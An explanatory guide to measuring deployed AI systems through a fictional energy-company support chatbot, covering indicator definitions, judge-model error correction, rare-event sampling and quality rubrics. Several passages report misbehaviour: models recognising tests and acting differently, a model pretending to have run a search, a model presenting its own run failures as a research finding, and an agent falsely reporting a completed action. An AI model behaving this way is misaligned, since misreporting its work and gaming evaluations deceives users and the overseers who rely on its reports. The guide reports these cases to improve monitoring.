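# Choosing production indicators for AI systems: quality, safety, refusal, calibration, fairness and user outcomes

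## What is a production indicator, and what can it tell an operator?

A production indicator is a quantity that an organisation computes repeatedly from the live use of an AI system, under a fixed definition, to inform a decision about that system. Software engineers say a system is "in production" when it is in service with real users rather than in development or testing. Examples of production indicators are the share of answers that quote a wrong price and the share of customers who come back the next day with the same question. The operator is the organisation that runs the system for its users, whether it built the underlying model or pays another company for access to it.

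Operators of ordinary software have long monitored whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. An AI system can pass all of those checks and still give bad answers, so its operator also has to monitor output quality, safety, refusals, calibration (whether the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right), fairness between groups of users, and user outcomes (what happens to users afterwards). User outcomes are usually the reason the operator wanted the system, but they are the hardest to measure, and measurements in the other five areas can improve without any change in user outcomes.

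The example here is a fictional energy company, and all its figures are illustrative. Its support assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model, handles 100,000 conversations a week. Customers ask why a bill went up, send in meter readings, request payment plans and occasionally report a smell of gas. The company has the common problem of having to decide each week whether the assistant is working, when the logs hold far more text than anyone can read.

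### Why tests before release do not settle the question

Before launch, the company runs an offline evaluation, in which it gives the assistant a fixed set of prompts and grades the answers. This catches many faults but gives a poor estimate of how often the assistant will fail with real customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

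*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's test results with live ChatGPT traffic across several releases. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses real prompts that provoked misbehaviour from earlier models. When the live rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, these hard prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Replaying a random sample of past conversations through the new model got the direction right 92% of the time. The comparison rests on a small number of categories, because the hard-prompt test covers only disallowed content such as sexual material. OpenAI was also assessing its own method. Hard prompts are also used to show how a model behaves under stress in rare and severe cases, which is a different purpose from forecasting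 live failure rates.

Models can also tell many tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test will distort the result. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, but one forecast based on them greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors, including this one, seem to have come from differences between the replay and live environments.

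Traffic can change after testing. Suppose the energy company writes its test prompts in summer. In January, after a price rise and a cold spell, far more customers ask about debt and disconnection. Those questions are harder, so the share of wrong answers goes up even though the model has not changed. An AI system may also behave differently when it receives the same input twice, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). So one correct answer in a test is weak evidence about what the next customer will get.

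Failures of this kind also raise no alarm. Software returns an error code when a database goes down, but an AI system can state a wrong tariff as fluently as a right one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls these silent failures, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its relevance, fairness or safety deteriorates.

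Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its programming assistant, between 4 March and 16 April. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change made the product worse for a different slice (a defined part of the traffic) on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problem. The bug had also got past human and automated code review and several layers of testing. User reports eventually led the company to the causes. A broader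 set of tests, run with individual instructions removed, showed only after that that the instruction about length had caused a 3% drop.

### The parts of a definition

Suppose the energy company decides to track "accuracy". It still has to decide how to measure accuracy and what level is good enough. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates these decisions, which people tend to conflate. The construct is the quality of interest, here accuracy. A measurement is a procedure that turns the construct into data, and a metric is a measurement that yields a number. The criterion is the level that counts as good enough.

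A complete definition of an indicator states the event it counts, the denominator, the population of traffic it covers, the time window, the measuring instrument and the decision it informs. Two teams at the energy company fill these in differently:

| Part of the definition | Model team | Customer service team |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | A correct answer | A conversation that the assistant handles itself, without a wrong answer |
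| Denominator | Answers | Conversations |
| Population | Conversations the assistant tried to handle | All conversations, including those it passed to staff |
| Time window | One week | One week |
| Instrument | Comparison with billing records | Comparison with billing records |
| Decision | Whether to keep the current version | How many people to employ on the phones |

Assume for simplicity that both teams know the correct label, or ground truth, for every answer. In one week the assistant passes 20,000 of its 100,000 conversations to staff without answering. In the other 80,000 it gives 240,000 answers, and 12,000 of them, spread across 10,000 conversations, are wrong. The model team divides the 228,000 correct answers by 240,000 and reports an accuracy of 95%. The customer service team divides the 70,000 conversations that the assistant answered without errors by 100,000 and reports 70%.

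Now the company makes the assistant more cautious, so that it hands over 30,000 conversations, mostly difficult ones. In the remaining 70,000 it gives 210,000 answers, with 6,300 errors in 5,250 conversations. The model team's accuracy rises to 97%, while the customer service team's falls to about 65%. Both teams calculated correctly from the same logs, but they define "accuracy" differently, and they can't settle whether it went up or down until they compare definitions.

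An operator also needs to know which event an indicator counts and which population it covers. Williams and colleagues specify both. They count misbehaviour only in the last response of the stretch of conversation under review. They exclude business customers, temporary chats, developers using the API, and any conversation with a file attached. Treating their results as rates for "ChatGPT" as a whole would extend them to traffic that was not measured.

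They report that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more within the life of one model version than between versions, though the reverse was true for the categories with the largest swings. Updates to the model's standing instructions during the same period complicate this comparison. Even so, a difference between the week before a release and the week after is weak evidence that the new model caused it.

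OpenAI used another model with a written prompt as the grader, froze that prompt before release, and ran the same procedure on live traffic afterwards. If the graders had changed in between, the rates could have moved with no change in the system. Freezing a grading procedure keeps it consistent but does not make it correct, and Williams and colleagues say that their graders, though validated, may be imperfect.

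Operators most often leave out the decision, perhaps because a number looks complete without one. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and found teams that could not act on their evaluation results, because they could see failures but could not tell whether the cause was the prompt, the part of the system that looks up documents, or the model. The interviews show that this problem exists but not how common it is, since the participants were volunteers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences. A usable entry for the energy company might be "If more than 2% of conversations about tariffs contain a wrong price two weeks in a row, the product manager restores the previous prompt." This entry includes a threshold, a person and an action. Writing it could also help the company notice if it has no record of which prompt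 was live in which week.

### From request to outcome

A customer writes to an assistant that her bill has doubled (the request). The assistant replies that the company estimated her last meter reading and that she can send a real one (the output). She then sends the reading, rephrases her request, gives a thumbs-down or closes the window (her reaction). Three weeks later, either the company has corrected the bill or she has paid money she did not owe (the outcome).

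An operator can measure at any point along this chain. Output indicators measure what the system says or does, such as the share of answers with a wrong tariff. User signals record what people do or say in the product, such as a rating, a repeated question or a return visit. Outcome indicators measure what happened to the user or to others afterwards, such as the share of disputed bills that were right a month later. Request counts measure demand and not performance directly, but without them the company cannot tell whether the assistant got worse or January's requests were harder.

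Output indicators are practical because the logs are complete and available immediately, and the operator controls what it is measuring. The main expense is judging each output, which requires people or a judge model (an AI model that grades another system's outputs and makes its own errors).

User signals are easy to collect but ambiguous. A customer who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up. Asking customers directly introduces a different bias. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that customers tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

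Outcome indicators come closest to measuring what the company wants to know, but they arrive late, often from a different database, and can reflect causes other than the AI system. A clerk might have corrected the bill anyway, for example. Naveed and colleagues found ten sources that reported difficulty in linking technical measurements to business results, and only three that offered any help. Those three mostly provided dashboards that show the two kinds of number side by side, without establishing whether one caused the other.

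Operators use proxies, which are measurements that stand in for others that are slower or harder to obtain. For example, the share of correct answers stands in for the share of solved problems. A proxy is reasonable as long as it moves together with the thing it replaces, and somebody has to check that it does. The two can diverge when a customer misunderstands a correct answer or thanks the assistant for a wrong one. Naveed and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose accuracy on test data holds steady while its users grow less satisfied.

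### How the field stands

No accepted set of indicators exists for an operator to copy. The nearest thing to an official starting point is the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It sorts the monitoring of live AI systems into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operational monitoring, or whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service;
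- human factors, which takes in the quality of outputs and how transparent the system is to people;
- security against attack and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts, meaning wide downstream effects, including whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

These are areas to look at, with no events, denominators or thresholds specified. One expert whom NIST consulted said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another did not know what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

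The categories come from a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, so the quotations are near-verbatim. The report gives the number of participants as over 250, but the attendance figures it lists add up to 216. These flaws matter little for a catalogue of problems that experienced people raise, but the catalogue does not measure how common each problem is or show that any monitoring method works.

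Naveed and colleagues searched academic papers and material published elsewhere, such as company websites, for evidence on whether monitoring methods work. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, then followed citations. From more than 7,000 initial hits, they ended with 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. They found no formal evaluation for 45 of the 78. Another 24 had been tested on fixed datasets or in controlled settings, and nine had been evaluated in live production.

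All but three of the 45 come from outside the academic literature, mainly from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools, where one would not expect to find experiments. A vendor may have tested its tool without publishing the results, so the count measures public evidence and partly reflects which documents the review included. The reviewers also did not check the evaluations they found or grade the sources by quality. The figure of nine is harder to explain this way, because the review excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployments and so already favoured approaches that somebody had put to use.

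The public record is even thinner for generative AI, which the energy company runs. Of the 50 relevant sources, 46 are non-academic and 33 are tool websites. One vendor reports monitoring more than ten billion model runs, which is evidence of sales but not of accurate alerts. Most sources cover monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, fewer cover the effects on users and the business, and none covers the whole system. A company that buys a monitoring product can therefore expect plenty of ready-made output indicators, but it will have to test their reliability on its own traffic and will probably have to build its own outcome indicators.

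## How can an operator count events that nobody has labelled?

The accuracy figures for the energy company are based on the assumption that both teams knew which answers were wrong. But nobody has checked 100,000 conversations, so the company has to estimate the number of wrong answers using methods that are sometimes wrong themselves.

The simplest method is to have people read a random sample of conversations. If staff read 400 and find a wrong answer in 40, the estimated share of conversations with a wrong answer is 10%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. The margin depends on how many conversations staff read and hardly at all on total traffic, so 400 would work about as well for a company with ten times as many customers. The sample has to be random because conversations that customers complained about are a poor guide to the rest.

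Reading is slow, so operators also use software that labels every conversation. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to detect one kind of event, such as a report of a gas leak. It usually produces a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a conversation is flagged. A judge model follows written grading instructions, which the operator can rewrite to cover a new event. With either method, errors do not average out as traffic grows.

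### Correcting for a judge model's errors

An instrument's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that are true cases, and it depends on how common the event is as well as on the instrument. An operator estimates all three by having people label some conversations and comparing their labels with the instrument's flags.

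Suppose the company's judge model flags 12% of conversations as containing a wrong answer, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Some flags are faulty conversations that the judge caught, and others are sound conversations that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

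The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%. Of the 12,000 flags, about 7,470 are correct and 4,530 are false, so precision is 62%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The 2025 paper shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the event is uncommon and too low when it is common. For the energy company's judge, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%. The uncorrected rate also understates change. If the company halved its true rate of wrong answers, from 9.3% to 4.7%, the uncorrected rate would fall only from 12% to 8.5%.

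The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the company had measured its judge on 100 faulty and 100 sound conversations, the interval would run from about 2% to 14%. With 1,000 of each, it would run from 7.5% to 10.9%. Running the judge on more conversations would barely narrow either interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget. Under it, this company would label nearly four times as many sound conversations as faulty ones, because sound conversations are much more common and a small error in the false-flag rate therefore has a larger effect on the corrected estimate.

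In simulations with a judge that wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones, intervals built on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. But those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to detect most changes between releases.

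An operator can therefore sometimes get a better estimate without the judge. If staff labelled 200 random conversations and counted the wrong answers, the margin would be about four points either way, which is narrower than the corrected judge achieves with its 200 labels. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected judge gives the narrower margin. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 even in the most favourable case, where half of all answers are correct. By the same formula, they must be about 0.93 for an event that occurs in 9% of conversations and 0.99 for one that occurs in 1%. None of the seven judges they assessed with Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

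### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference also combines the judge's verdicts with human labels, but it does not require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's rate across all traffic and subtracts the judge's average overcount, measured on a small random sample that people have also labelled. Suppose staff label 500 random conversations. The judge flagged 60 of them, and staff find wrong answers in 47. The judge overcounted by 13 in 500, or 2.6 points, so the company subtracts 2.6 points from the judge's 12% rate across all traffic and estimates 9.4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased whatever the sizes of the two samples.

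The method gains precision when the gap between judge and human labels varies less across conversations than the human labels do. With a poor judge, it can be less precise than human labels alone. A refinement multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, so that a poor judge counts for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone.

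The table compares the methods for the energy company if the true rate is 9.3% and a judge labels all 100,000 conversations. In every row except the first, staff have also labelled 500 random conversations.

| Method | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | ±0.2 points, but around 12% instead of 9.3% |
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±2.8 points |
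| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±1.9 points |

The raw rate looks by far the most precise, but it is the only estimate that is wrong on average. The best of the others is as precise as an estimate from about 900 human labels alone. Using the judge therefore saves roughly 400 labels, which is worthwhile, though the company still has to collect 500.

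Prediction-powered inference can give wrong estimates on live traffic if the company measures the judge's overcount once and keeps subtracting it after the true rate of wrong answers changes. Suppose the overcount was 2.7 points in summer, and the true rate doubles to 18.7% in January. The judge will then flag 19% of conversations, and subtracting 2.7 points gives 16.3%, which is too low because the overcount changes with the true rate. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity still gives 18.7%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true rate differed between the labelled sample and the test data.

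Their result holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and January's questions about debt may be harder to grade as well as harder to answer. A fresh random sample of human labels each week or month deals with both problems. Staff should decide in advance how to draw it, because adding labels wherever the results look interesting would invalidate the standard method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference require a sampling scheme that does not depend on earlier results, although newer extensions allow some adaptive selection.

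*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) lists what anyone who publishes a judge-based figure should disclose, including whether and how it was corrected, how many human labels the correction used, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and which sources of random error the confidence interval covers. It also warns against using one set of human labels to correct two models' scores without justification. A judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, and when the models are nearly tied, a small bias left after correction can rank the worse one higher. The energy company faces this problem whenever it compares a new version of the assistant with the old one.

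### Rare events

Suppose that in 100 of the week's 100,000 conversations a customer describes a gas leak and the assistant treats it as a billing question. A classifier for this failure has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, both better than the judge model's. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flags 999 (1%) of the other 99,900 conversations. Only 8% of its flags are correct, so a weekly chart of them would mostly show false alarms. The flagged rate is about eleven times the true rate.

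In theory the correction still works and returns exactly 0.1%, but the company has to know the specificity very accurately. If the specificity were really 0.991, the classifier would flag 989 conversations, and a company that still assumed 0.99 would calculate a true rate slightly below zero. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would have to label about 38,000 conversations that do not contain the failure.

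A plain random sample does little better. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the company should expect one true case, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. It makes more sense for staff to read all 1,089 flagged conversations, which confirms the 90 true cases, and then look for the ones the classifier missed.

Stratified sampling is the standard way to do this. The operator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, samples each at its own rate, and weights each result by the size of its stratum. The energy company might read every flagged conversation and a random 3,000 of the 98,911 unflagged ones. Only ten of the unflagged conversations are missed cases, so the sample will probably contain none. In that case, pooling everything that staff read would give 90 cases in 4,089 conversations, or 2.2%, which is far too high because flagged conversations are over-represented.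 Weighting by stratum gives 90 cases in 100,000, or 0.09%.

The unflagged stratum may still contain cases even though the sample of 3,000 had none. If the true rate in a stratum is r, the chance that n random conversations contain no case is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That allows up to 99 missed cases in the unflagged stratum, so the company can say that the weekly total is at least 90 and probably no more than 189.

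The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the readers recognise every case. If they overlook one in five, the bound rises to 0.125%. The company can lower the bound by reading more conversations or by using what it knows about the failure. If 500 customers a week mention gas along with a smell, a leak or feeling ill, staff can make those conversations a stratum and read all of them. They will still miss a customer who writes only that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs, so they also need to sample the remaining conversations.

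### When judge models fail

The arithmetic so far assumes that a judge's error rates are stable, but some errors follow patterns that can make one system look better than another. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly from Google staff, describes two well-documented biases, towards longer answers and towards the judge model's own answers. It recommends using a judge from a different model family than the system under test and validating the judge against expert labels.

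An energy company that uses one model as both assistant and judge risks inflated scores. The judge may also miss the assistant's errors, since a model that misreads a tariff table when answering may misread it again when grading. If the company later moves the assistant to the judge's model family, measured quality may rise on the day of the switch even if the answers are no better.

Changing the judge can shift the measured error rate as much as changing the assistant. Suppose the provider updates the judge model and its specificity improves from 0.95 to 0.99, while its sensitivity and the assistant stay the same. The flagged rate drops from 12% to 8.4%. If the company keeps using the old correction, it will report that wrong answers have fallen from 9.3% to 4.5%, even though the true rate has not changed. Freezing the grading prompt, as OpenAI did in its comparison of tests with live traffic,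 prevents this only if the judge model also stays fixed. When a provider retires a judge, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same human-labelled conversations and restate the earlier figures.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research proposals, uses several of these precautions. It keeps the same judge model within each version, never uses that model as a contestant, and has it compare every pair of proposals in both orders.

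*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and a human expert would agree with its labels 77% of the time, by the paper's estimate. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them. The rest ranged down to about 41%, and almost all were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

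With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of models is unreliable. The overall gap between models and experts is more certain, and it arose partly because the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting but only 48% at its lowest, which is a problem for an operator who wants to run a judge on every conversation with little computation.

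*InsightPro* (2026) reports more encouraging results on a similar task, in which three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts'. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves, except on soundness, where it fell short. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts, with correlations as low as 0.43. One possible reason for the difference from TASTE is that the 72 ideas came from six systems of varying quality, while a single process wrote and filtered all the TASTE proposals, which would make differences between them harder to detect.

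This problem also affects judgments of ordinary chatbot answers. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. Checking a quoted price against a tariff table is much easier than any of these tasks, and a judge may do it very well. The energy company therefore needs to validate the judge separately for each indicator, because a judge that is reliable on prices may be close to useless at assessing whether an explanation was helpful.

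### When people disagree

All these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that raters agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. But in medicine, according to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. The ten safety researchers who rated proposals for TASTE at first agreed with one another 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

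Baig and colleagues recorded the raters' discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one rater had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know the relevant earlier work. Careful reading and better briefing can reduce these disagreements. They will not remove the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. An operator can set these weights in the grading instructions, but they depend on what the company values, which raters can't discover from the transcripts.

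Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers kept only the judgments that raters had revised after discussion and marked as strongly confident. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 53% before it and 49% after it across all confidence levels. The strongly confident judgments were fewer than a fifth of the total. Keeping only clear cases is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs trustworthy answers. It would bias a production indicator, because ambiguous conversations are part of the traffic and probably contain more than their share of failures. The company should keep them in the sample, have a second and if necessary a third person read them, and report how often the readers disagreed.

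Percentage agreement is misleading for rare events. Two people who each flag 1% of conversations at random will agree on 98% of them, because both leave almost everything unflagged. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1.

People who agree little with each other can still give a reliable average rating. *TasteBench* (2026) uses ratings of food products by 627 untrained tasters, whose agreement (alpha) was only 0.077. But when the researchers split the panel in half and compared the two halves' average rankings, the reliability was 0.825. Averaging works here because the aim is to learn what people like on the whole, and individual quirks cancel out. The energy company could use average ratings in the same way to measure whether replies sound polite. To check whether a quoted price was right, it should look the price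 up, since a majority of readers can share the same mistake.

### Finding events that nobody has defined

The instruments described so far count events the company has already thought of. To find others, someone has to look through conversations without a checklist, which is slow and exposes customers' private affairs to staff. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a method for reviewing conversations this way at scale.

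Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. It then converts the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters. A model titles and describes each cluster, again without private details, and arranges the clusters into broader themes. Clio discards clusters that come from too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the themes and their sizes but not the conversations.

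At the energy company, such a method might reveal that several hundred customers a week ask the assistant whether they can safely turn off their heating to save money, a question that no existing test or classifier covers. Anthropic researchers have since used Clio in the same exploratory way to study conversations that may weaken users' control over their own lives.

Dropping small clusters protects privacy but also hides the rarest events, which may include the most serious ones. Cluster sizes are only a rough guide to prevalence, because they depend on what the model included in its summaries and on how finely the system divides the topics. Once the company has found the heating question, it can define the event precisely, have people label a random sample and use the methods above to estimate how often it occurs.

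## How should quality be defined for live traffic?

None of these methods works until the company has defined what it wants to count. "Was this a good answer?" is a poor question to put to staff or to a judge model. One reader will mark down a long-winded reply and another a wrong price, and the resulting score gives no hint of what to repair. It is easier to list the ways in which an answer to a particular kind of request can fail. Suppose the customer whose bill has doubled asks for a two-sentence explanation and a corrected bill:

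| Failure | Example | What staff check it against | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The assistant quotes last year's unit price | Tariff table and billing records | Factual claims |
| Unsupported claim | It promises a refund within five days, which the help page it consulted does not mention | The documents it consulted | Claims about company policy |
| Ignored instruction | It writes five paragraphs | Her request and the company's standing instructions | Requests that contain an instruction |
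| Unfinished task | It explains how corrections work but does not start one | Her account afterwards | Requests for an action |

Each type of request needs its own list of failures. For a reported gas leak, the most serious failure is leaving out the emergency number. One conversation can also contain several failures, so the company can't add the four rates together to get an overall failure rate. It needs a separate count of conversations with at least one failure, and probably another of those with a serious failure, since a five-paragraph answer annoys a customer but a wrong price costs her money.

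### Retrieval errors and generation errors

The assistant answers a tariff question in two steps. Search software finds the company documents that best match the question (retrieval), and the model writes a reply based on them (generation). A wrong price can come from either step, and each step needs a different fix. Some of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed struggled with this.

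The company can tell retrieval errors from generation errors if it logs the retrieved documents with each reply. When a price is wrong, staff look for the correct price in those documents. If it is there, the model misused it, which is a generation error. If it is missing, retrieval failed, though the model may also have erred by not reporting that it could not find the price. Staff can then insert the right document and run the question again. If the reply is still wrong, both steps need work.

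Suppose staff trace 100 wrong prices to their causes. In 55 cases the search missed the right page, in 30 the model misread it, and in 15 the page was out of date. A more capable model might fix the 30 misreadings, but it would have no correct price to read in the other 70.

The out-of-date pages are also a reason to count support and truth separately. A claim can match the retrieved document and still be false. It can also be true but unsupported, if the model produces the right price from its training data and no retrieved document contains it. That answer will probably be wrong after the next price change.

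### Factual errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart the company published with GPT-5 in August 2025, covers gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, OpenAI o3, as well as gpt-5-main and its predecessor, GPT-4o.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
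| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The last column, correct claims per response, is included because a model can easily improve on the other two measures by saying less. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the share of responses with a major error fell by 44%, but correct claims per response fell by 13%, so shorter or vaguer answers may explain part of the gain. They can't explain much of the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, where the share of responses with a major error fell by 78% and correct claims per response by only 6%.

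Later figures come from Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the release. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The two rates are compatible because a response contains many claims. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven claims has a 5.5% chance of containing an error.

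The same summary gives GPT-5 Thinking rates of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. In August 2025 OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for that model. The claim rate fell by three-quarters while the response rate rose by half, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model in between. It is still reasonable to compare models within one set of figures, but a trend line joining the two sets would be meaningless.

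A quality measure also depends on which conversations are sampled. According to AgentFred, a website about AI tools, OpenAI said in 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. An earlier answer in these conversations was probably wrong, so even an unchanged model would probably do better on a second try. To remove this effect, an operator has to run the old model again on the same conversations or use a random sample.

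### Partial credit and usable work

Graders often check longer pieces of work against a list of requirements, called a rubric, and report the share met. Work can meet a high share of the requirements and still be unacceptable. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In that October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected all of that work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the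 limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A rubric that gave equal credit for layout and for a sound conclusion would understate the seriousness of an error like that.

The two leaders were also close on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. A month later, their successors were again roughly tied on the index, but their scores on the work were no longer close. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

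Epoch's tasks are few and specific to a research group, and its own staff set the standard, so the 17 points don't predict how the two models would handle energy bills. But they do make it risky to choose between models on an index alone. Published benchmark scores can also come from settings an operator would not use. Fortune (2026) found a disclaimer in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that the scores were the maximum at any effort setting, while an operator usually picks one setting and pays for it on every request.

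The Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, gives no partial credit. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional, and the headline figure is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for the best model, Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. An energy company could report both the share of requirements met, which developers can use to see where to work, and the share of conversations that met all of them, which managers can use to see how many customers got what they needed.

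### When the assistant takes actions

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through other software as well as writing replies. Suppose the company lets its assistant set up payment plans. The assistant could tell a customer that her plan is in place when it has saved nothing, so the state of the company's database afterwards is much better evidence of success than the transcript.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses this test. Each of its 507 tasks has an expected final state, which software compares with the database after the agent finishes. Runs that crash count as failures, which matches a customer's experience. For a payment plan, the expected state would be one plan, for the right amount, on the right account, with nothing else changed. An agent that set up the plan but also cancelled the customer's direct debit would fail the last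 condition. Live requests don't come with an expected state, so the company has to derive it by rule for simple requests and have staff work it out for a sample of the others.

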